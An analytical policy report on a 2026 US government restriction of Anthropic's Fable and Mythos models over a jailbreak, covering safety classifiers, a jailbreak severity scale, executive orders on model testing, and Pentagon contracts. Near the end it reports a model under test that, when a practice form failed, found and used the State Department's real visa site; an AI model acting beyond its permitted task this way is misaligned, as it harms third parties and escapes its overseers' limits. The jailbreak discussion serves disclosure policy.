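| Question | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did the company get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate, and the order was a last resort | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| Did it know what the problem was? | They asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused | Officials gave no details of the threat on that call, and the letter gave none |
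| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It was narrow, and weaker models could do the same things |
| Had anyone misused it? | They suspected that a Chinese-linked group had | The White House never mentioned Chinese access |

The accounts of the timing are more compatible than they seem. If the 90 minutes began at 1 p.m., the deadline passed at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later. In that case, officials spent hours on the matter and Anthropic still got a very short deadline. The charge that Anthropic refused comes from David Sacks, a White House adviser and longstanding critic of the company, whom Nolan (2026) quotes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. It roughly matches Politico's account that Amodei made no promise to withdraw Fable. The suspicion about a Chinese-linked group has much weaker support, because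 Semafor, which reported it, could not find out what it was based on.

Anthropic published more technical evidence than the government did. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

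Officials had a reasonable answer, though they never gave it in detail. They worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. One told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, it matters little that Haiku could write the same code, because a person who gets past Fable's safeguards for an easy task might also get past them for a hard one.

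Fable's classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, which it calls a safety margin. It replied that Amazon's researchers had got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin, where the model does routine defensive work, and not for dangerous ones. That would explain why the report contained nothing that only Mythos could do. But one report without dangerous results does not prove that the same technique could never produce them. Settling the question required trying the technique on much harder targets. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the public has not seen the results.

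Some people saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, though Sacks denied this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, posting that every day proved the Pentagon right to throw the company out (Fortune (2026)). But the warning came from Amazon, and Bessent, who had helped repair relations with Anthropic in April, was among those pressing Amodei. The earlier quarrel may have made officials less patient without being the reason for the order.

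### Eighteen days of negotiation

By Sunday 14 June senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington, where the company wanted to show that it had already dealt with the problem. The US official said that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown did much of the talking. One source told Axios that Brown could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

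On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed off. It makes sense that the version with fewer safeguards came back first, because the government could vet its users, while Fable relied on its safeguards to prevent misuse by people no one had vetted.

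Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, a difference that matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, that would fall to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic watches for repeated attacks. Anthropic also said that what still got through was not detailed enough to help an attacker.

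As a side effect, Fable refused more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In June the government was mainly concerned about attackers, but these refusals affect programmers, including people trying to make their own software safer.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which Fable had when Commerce restricted it, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This can still be consistent with CAISI's rejection of the first fixes, because strong safeguards may have a specific hole. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI when asked who had done the analysis. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before 12 June. If CAISI supplied the basis for the order, it helped to justify restricting a company that deals with it voluntarily.

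### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version soon after Fable's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical, with each level meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four things and add up the scores:

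- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the total if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. Anthropic illustrates a zero gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

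By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably also have been rated CJS-0, if one accepts Anthropic's tests. An official might object that the scale presupposes an answer to the disputed question, because it rates a jailbreak by what it has been shown to do, while the officials feared what it might do next. The scale also compares jailbreaks with existing tools, so a jailbreak's severity rating falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if attackers can do just as much damage with the jailbreak.

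### The four commitments

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three undertakings by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models, and to inform it of malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's announcement that day set out four commitments in more detail. These overlap with Lutnick's three and go beyond them.

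**Early access.** Anthropic promised to give "designated government partners" expanded access, before broad release, to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Its 2024 agreement with the testing centre already provided for access to major new models, and officials had tested Fable. Anthropic has now also promised access to the accompanying safeguards and staff to work beside the evaluators. It did not name the partners or say how many days of access they would get. Commerce could argue that a missed test breached the undertaking on protocols, but that undertaking is worded very generally.

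There is little public evidence of whether this happened. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and its system card mentions external testing of the model's ability to do AI research, without naming the testers in that passage. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The releases suggest the government was satisfied enough not to stop them, but they don't show what its evaluators saw beforehand.

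The commitment to give **rapid notice of jailbreaks** was the largest formal change. Amazon and Anthropic already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which six companies could share information about threats, but that did not oblige them to tell the government. Anthropic now promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it built in response. It also promised to send officials its threat intelligence reports before publication and to join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409.

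The company still decides what is "significant", and its only deadline is "quickly". Lutnick's undertaking on malicious activity gives Commerce a stronger claim to reports of actual misuse than to reports of jailbreaks found by friendly researchers. Anthropic has opened a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable. In the September system card, it wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak of Opus 5.5, a term that matches the top of its scale. This suggests that it is collecting and grading reports. Only the company and the recipients know whether it passes them on, since neither has published a count.

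Government and company researchers had worked together before, most successfully on the nuclear classifier. Anthropic promised to scale up this joint research with dedicated teams, a "significant" allocation of computing power and help from its safety and red-teaming experts, but it gave no figures. None of Lutnick's three undertakings mentions research, so Commerce would struggle to call a small allocation a breach. No public account seems to show how much computing power the government has received. The testing centre, with its small budget and no permanent director, may also have had trouble using what Anthropic offered.

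**A common industry standard.** Anthropic promised to work towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and to contribute tests and tools that the government could apply to every developer. The draft severity scale is the clearest public result of the four commitments. But Anthropic can only promise to try, because a common standard needs its competitors' agreement. The commitment also serves Anthropic's interest, since a shared scale would make it harder for officials to punish one developer for a flaw that all developers have.

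Jiemian News (2026), a Chinese outlet, reported that by October Anthropic was also working with the government to let more vetted organisations use its most capable models for cybersecurity. This is evidence of continued cooperation, but on customers' access to models rather than the government's access to safety information.

### Were these promises voluntary?

All four commitments count as voluntary because no statute required them. But Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic broke the three commitments in his letter, so those three were more like licence conditions, even though there was no licence. The 1996 encryption rules worked similarly, except that the government published their terms.

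Anthropic's other commitments are harder to classify. The company had been working with officials on the executive order for ten weeks and wrote that the commitments partly reflected earlier work. Its offers of computing power and research staff went further than anything on Lutnick's list. Anthropic may have offered more than it needed to because it didn't know what would satisfy the government, because it already had such plans, or because it wanted to reassure investors before its listing. Probably all three reasons contributed, but the public documents don't show how much each one mattered.

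Other companies also drew lessons from the export order. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, disclaims any mandatory licensing. Yet Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

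### Notice without protection

Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release and let it test the model, but this protected the company for less than four days. The officials it had told overlapped with those who acted, since CAISI and the export bureau are both part of Commerce. Anthropic also had no friendly agency to turn to. Bessent had been its closest equivalent to an ally in April, but in June he told Amodei on the phone that he was making a "bad decision". One would expect this when the president directs the agencies himself.

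A company might conclude from the order that it should tell the government less. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage laboratories from being transparent. Anthropic's frankness about Mythos had also helped make the case against the company. It had spent two months warning that the model was too dangerous for general release, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken Anthropic at its word.

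Yet Anthropic promised to share more, and the disclosure inequality suggests why. The report that hurt the company came from an outsider, so keeping quiet would not have prevented the order. If Anthropic had taken Amazon's finding to CAISI itself, along with the comparison to weaker models, officials would at least have heard its explanation before Jassy's alarm. There is no public evidence that it did so in the days it had. The order gives developers a reason to report a flaw first when somebody else already knows about it, but no such reason to volunteer one that only their own engineers have noticed.

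### Reporting another company's flaws

Amazon told the developer, Anthropic, first, as security researchers usually recommend, but Jassy spoke to Bessent so soon afterwards that Anthropic had little time to fix anything. Jassy may not have expected export controls, and he had stressed that the concern applied to all frontier models. Amazon could not control what officials did with the report, and they took the models away from Amazon's customers too. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about having "snitched".

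A partner in the same position might now wait longer before telling the government, or ask for assurance about how officials will use the report. A competitor has an incentive to report sooner, because the June order showed that a call to a senior official could take a rival's best product off the market within about a day. Nobody has shown that any of the other five companies called for that reason. Competitors are restrained mainly by the risk that the same technique works on their own models, but in June officials were prepared to restrict only Anthropic's.

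A shared severity scale would help, because officials could ask someone reporting a jailbreak for a score and for the results of the same test on other models. It would not settle who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes from experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. He and his co-authors found that the laboratories listen to such reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. A researcher whose report a developer dismisses may well go to the government next. Until someone independent can grade the finding, officials will have to decide whether to believe an alarmed outsider or a company defending its product.

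## The contest over who tests frontier models

When officials had to judge the jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, they relied on two sets of government testers, CAISI and the NSA. By then the administration had been arguing for weeks about who should test frontier models and how much the public should learn from the tests. CAISI had the agreements with developers but little money or political protection. The NSA was far larger, could test in secret, and also wanted to use the models in its own work.

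### Five testing agreements

In May, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of companies that had agreed to its tests to five. Axios reported that the agreements covered evaluations before and after release, as well as related research. Commerce had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan.

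The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and on clearing new models before release. The agreements must have taken longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports can't have prompted them. But a developer that expected the government to test its models anyway had a good reason to prefer CAISI, which could not block a release or punish anyone.

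Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House publicly urged Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting its models for review.

Outsiders may now find it harder to learn what the companies agreed to. In an August letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna cited public reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements.

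### The order Trump pulled

In May the White House prepared a draft order on defending computer systems against AI-assisted hackers, which also provided for evaluating the most capable models before release. President Trump pulled it hours before he was due to sign it. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, pieces together what the main officials wanted, largely from Politico's reporting:

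- **Scott Bessent**, the Treasury Secretary, pushed for the order. He reportedly worried that the national cyber director was too slow to address risks to infrastructure and the financial system.
- **Sean Cairncross**, the national cyber director, reportedly resisted a more aggressive response. Frazier finds this hard to square with Cairncross's confirmation, when he promised to look for barriers to sharing information between government and companies.
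- **David Sacks**, the administration's former AI czar, reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw the order, and claimed to speak for the industry. He argued that developers already worked with the government before releasing models, and that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow.

Sacks had a point about the developers' cooperation, since Anthropic had shared Mythos with parts of the government and five companies had agreed to CAISI's tests. But he treated this voluntary cooperation as a reason not to give it a firmer basis.

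Neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing. This reflected worse on Cairncross, because coordinating cyber policy is the main job of his office, ONCD. Congress created ONCD in 2021, and it had 85 staff.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The best-known change cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, which influenced his decision to sign, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. The Wall Street Journal described the result as a win for both Bessent and Cairncross, which is hard to reconcile with Cairncross's reported resistance. He may have objected only to details of the earlier draft, or to Bessent's leading role. The anonymous sources may also have described the dispute in ways that suited them.

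### Who holds which piece of Executive Order 14409

The signed order splits the work among more agencies than necessary. The table follows the text that the White House and the Federal Register published.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of cyber capability and a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | ONCD, the president's science adviser and NIST |
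| Decide that a model is "covered" | The NSA's director | ONCD, the science adviser, CISA and others from the Pentagon |
| Design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | ONCD, the science adviser, NIST and the developers |
| Choose the "trusted partners" that get a covered model early | The government and the developer together | The order does not name an agency |
| Run the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | ONCD, NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators |

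The order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent, NIST, a consulting role in designing the tests and the framework. The most important decision is whether a model is covered, and the order does not require the NSA's director to consult Commerce on it, even though Commerce has the testing agreements.

The order's wording of that decision is ambiguous. It has the agencies "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a model, or both. The director has the final word on any of these readings, but a developer might want to know whether the Treasury can argue about what the threshold should be.

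A developer that takes part can first ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The text counts back from the release to partners, which may come much earlier than public release, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The text sets a maximum but no minimum, so two days of access would satisfy it.

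The government then helps choose the partners, which gives officials some influence over who gets a new model first. They had already used such influence informally with Mythos. An electricity company that wants to fix its software before attackers get a similar model may have to convince both the developer and the government to give it early access.

The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicated work. If several companies use powerful models to search the same widely used program for flaws, they may all report the same flaw while nobody checks another program. The clearinghouse is also supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its next budget.

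The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only Section 3, on frontier models, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore impose an export licence on Fable 5 ten days after the signing without contradicting the order's text, though this would have surprised a developer that had read only the disclaimer.

The order gives developers less protection than its language suggests. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, among other things. A use requirement could stop an agency from using a safety test as evidence for a penalty, but the order doesn't spell one out. It also creates no right a company could enforce in court, so a developer would need to get any such protection from a contract or another law.

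Anthropic nevertheless called the order "an important step" in a statement quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. CIO Dive reported that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called the order a "course correction" that could not undo years of damage to the country's cyber defences.

Setting the threshold may be the hardest part. Nguyen, in *The AI Security Executive Order Is Finally Here*, points out that a model that looks unremarkable when tested alone may become a potent hacking tool once someone builds it into an automated system with access to real networks. The NSA could therefore correctly find that a model is below the threshold in June, and that finding could be wrong by August even though the developer has changed nothing.

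### What the public and allies learn

By 9 June officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

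There is a reasonable case for keeping such results secret. Criminals could use published results to learn which models are unusually good at breaking into hospital networks and how testers got past their safeguards. Published tests also lose their value, because developers can train models to pass them. And a company may give testers a version of its model with fewer safeguards if it knows that embarrassing results won't be made public.

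Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, accepted part of this case. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he supported the NSA's role and asked that it work alongside CAISI (Senator Budd's office, 2026). But he argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models help businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". This is a modest request, because testers can publish a conclusion without revealing the method.

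The halt was not total. CAISI did similar work in July, when it and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Khanna, a California Democrat, made a narrower complaint in his August letter, citing press reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models left out whether the models repeat Communist Party talking points. Under Trump's own AI action plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The argument for secrecy is very weak here, because knowing that a chatbot avoids discussing Tiananmen Square doesn't help a hacker.

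Officials also kept the testing programme's rules secret. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework but did not release the document, the measures it used or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official told reporters that the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

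The framework document had still not appeared in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair if companies feel unable to refuse the arrangement, but it's hard to know whether they do without seeing the document.

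The reasons for hiding test questions do not justify hiding the rules. The government could tell the public which agencies receive a model, how long they keep it and what they may do with the results, without revealing the threshold or any tests.

The question about foreign governments had become urgent in September, when ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Leading developers had let the British institute test their models before release since it opened in 2023, and that arrangement was also voluntary.

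A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. This concern is sensible, given that Mythos had reportedly found flaws in classified US systems. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", though if so, the government had not made it widely known.

Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and it said in its announcement that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also concerned models the two companies had launched on 22 September, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. This was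 the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. British testers could presumably use the public versions, but those have their safeguards on, and testing them after launch is too late to fix problems before release.

If American and British testers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a hazard, together they would catch it before release 75% of the time. If the British could test only after release, that would fall to 50%. The loss would be smaller if both teams tended to miss the same things, or if the Americans finished quickly enough for the British to test before release too. But the request meant that an institute much better funded than CAISI had to wait for the American agencies.

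Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been willing to share with Britain, but another government asked them not to. An outsider who counted only the models that reached British testers would see a decline and might wrongly conclude that the companies had become less willing to cooperate.

### What agencies pass to each other

CISA should benefit more than any other civilian agency from knowing what new models can do to a power station or a water company. But it has already lost many staff, and Trump's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported in the spring that CISA, which one industry source described as "at the table, not in the game", had little influence over the government's response to Mythos and had never replaced its chief AI officer.

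Another source told Axios that the cuts and the uncertainty about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. The source said that many of CISA's remaining staff were experienced, but that the staff no longer seemed to have the authority to work with industry as they once had. This is one anonymous opinion, and some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. Still, it describes a problem separate from fear of punishment. A company willing to report an attack may not do so if its contact at the agency has left and it doesn't know who took over.

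The June order did not clearly fix this. CISA had been central to warning about software flaws, but the order made it one of several agencies advising the Treasury's clearinghouse. The Treasury may be a natural contact for a bank, but it probably isn't for a rural water company.

CISA's position remained weak in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A month later CISA was still missing from public discussions of the group. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

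The White House also moved closer to controlling CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If both officials are right, Commerce gave up some control willingly, and sharing management of the centre worked badly.

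Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a November story published by ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear how many CAISI officials report to that office or whether anyone in it can change their findings.

The conflicts earlier in the year are the best argument for central control. A White House office that had the testers' results might have noticed the contradictions between agencies earlier and settled them. Supporters of the move also think it could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, both of which it needs.

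Critics fear that the White House could politicise the testing, and that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry. A developer the White House dislikes would instead fear that officials might make its results look worse. The reported removal of Collin Burns because of his former employer makes this fear a little more credible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding in either direction.

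In the disclosure inequality, central control raises the chance that a safety report reaches someone who can punish the company. It may also make punishment less arbitrary, because officials who read the whole report may be less likely to act on a rumour. Much depends on whether whoever is in charge can restrain the other agencies, which ONCD mostly could not do.

In 2026, Cairncross was able to restrain a leading developer and another department's testing centre, apparently without any special legal power. Yet he could not settle the argument over AI policy with the Treasury Secretary, who had influence with the president.

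Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reports that he had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton will also run ONCD until the Senate confirms Davies.

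Clayton is now the intelligence chief, the AI czar, the head of the task force and the acting cyber director. This should make coordination easier, since ONCD and the task force are unlikely to disagree while the same man runs both. It also means that, if the October plan went ahead, some of the government's civilian testers probably report partly to the head of the intelligence community, whose agencies want to use the models. A senior administration official told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that the arrangement is temporary and that Clayton's jobs overlap. A former senior official complained that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team".

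CISA at least has begun to rebuild its staff. About 400 candidates are going through hiring or clearance, and the agency plans at least 600 more hires, according to Sabin. But senators in both parties oppose Trump's nominee to lead it, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir. New staff will also need time to get to know the companies whose reports they are supposed to receive.

### What developers hand over

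Developers appear to have given the government access to more models in 2026 than in any earlier year, despite the quarrels. Three more companies had signed agreements with CAISI by May, and the June order added another way to share models with the government. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part in the new programme (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Nobody has published how many models companies have submitted under the framework, so its effect on sharing is unknown.

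The NSA's interest in these models goes beyond safety. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. A developer that gives the NSA a model for testing is therefore also showing it to a likely customer. This could make the developer more generous with access and its engineers' time, but less forthcoming about the model's weaknesses, because disclosing them could hurt a sale.

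The order also does not explain how the new testing route fits with the old one. A developer that has already given CAISI a model for three weeks may have to do the same for the NSA, with the same few engineers explaining the same odd results. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems would create a target for attackers. For that reason, a developer might reasonably share less with three agencies than with one, even if it trusted all three.

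Events in October were a better test of candour. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when the practice form failed to load, the model found and used the real one. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said the incident had not compromised any of its systems.

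Anthropic had lost its case against the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit less than two weeks earlier. A company set on telling the government as little as possible would have been tempted to keep quiet about 20 incomplete forms that nobody had processed. But Anthropic had reasons to speak up, because the forms were in the department's own records and it had promised in June to tell officials about significant misuse and jailbreaks. The published accounts do not make clear how long Anthropic had known about them.

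The Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by announcing that all AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the harm, which it called a national security obligation, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement did not set out any penalty or means of enforcement. As far as is publicly known, the government did not punish Anthropic. After the June order on Fable, a company that reported its own mistakes would have expected a worse result.

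A few days later the task force chose Emil Michael to design the reporting process. Michael is the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei over the winter and then written the memo calling Anthropic a risk. His office may be a practical choice, because the Pentagon has many more people with security clearances than CAISI does. He may also design a process that sends the reports to somebody else, but every developer's lawyers can read his memo in the court record.

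The day after his appointment, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of AI models. The three agencies could evidently still agree on how developers should prepare for an incident, while the question of who would receive incident reports had gone to the Pentagon.

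## Contracts and published safety policies at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic

Most of the evidence so far concerns Anthropic, the one frontier developer that took the Pentagon to court. OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand for "all lawful uses" in early 2026 and accepted it. If government pressure weakens safety commitments, the three companies' contracts and published policies should have weakened in the same months.

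A developer can limit what the Pentagon does with its model in several ways, which press accounts often conflate. A contractual ban forbids a use even where the law allows it, and the developer can end the contract if the customer breaks the ban. A technical safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests, works without legal action but only on requests it can recognise. A promise by the Pentagon to follow existing law adds the least, because the Pentagon already had to follow the law and can rewrite its own internal policies. The promise still has some value because it lets the company end the contract over a violation that nobody else might be able to challenge.

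### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day it published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over the first two.

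The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This is mostly a promise to follow existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, senior review of some systems and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons.

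OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by changing its policy. The published wording supports this for the testing requirement, which cites a directive dated January 2023. But the wording on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a Pentagon lawyer could take that to mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

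OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. Its models run only in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as drones. The company runs and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The restriction to data centres is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without a radio link, but a weapon with a link could in principle take instructions from a data centre, and OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers to detect this use.

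These terms gave OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude. Yet less than three weeks later, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, though the Pentagon had apparently accepted a similar risk from OpenAI. This suggests that the Pentagon cared more about who decided which uses were acceptable than about a vendor's technical control, or that it trusted OpenAI more.

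On 2 March the two sides amended the contract. The original text had ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left open how much constraint was enough. Under the new text, the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial sources. Agencies can often buy records, such as people's locations, that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The Pentagon also affirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

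The amendment is much closer to a contractual ban, though it covers only deliberate surveillance and opens with "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI said it made shared principles clearer. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company should not have rushed the announcement out on a Friday. Given the controversy over the deal, public criticism probably helped tighten a commitment that the Pentagon's demands had kept loose.

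OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is plausible for technical safeguards, but Anthropic's contractual ban on autonomous weapons was stricter. OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

### What Google and xAI accepted

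xAI, Elon Musk's company, had signed first. By 23 February it had agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems for "all lawful use", as a defence official confirmed in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then Claude had been the only model in those systems, and the Pentagon needed a possible replacement before it could threaten Anthropic convincingly. Officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to meet the same standard. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called the phrase highly unusual for a contract. xAI did not respond to Axios, and there is no public text that would show whether it kept any limits of its own.

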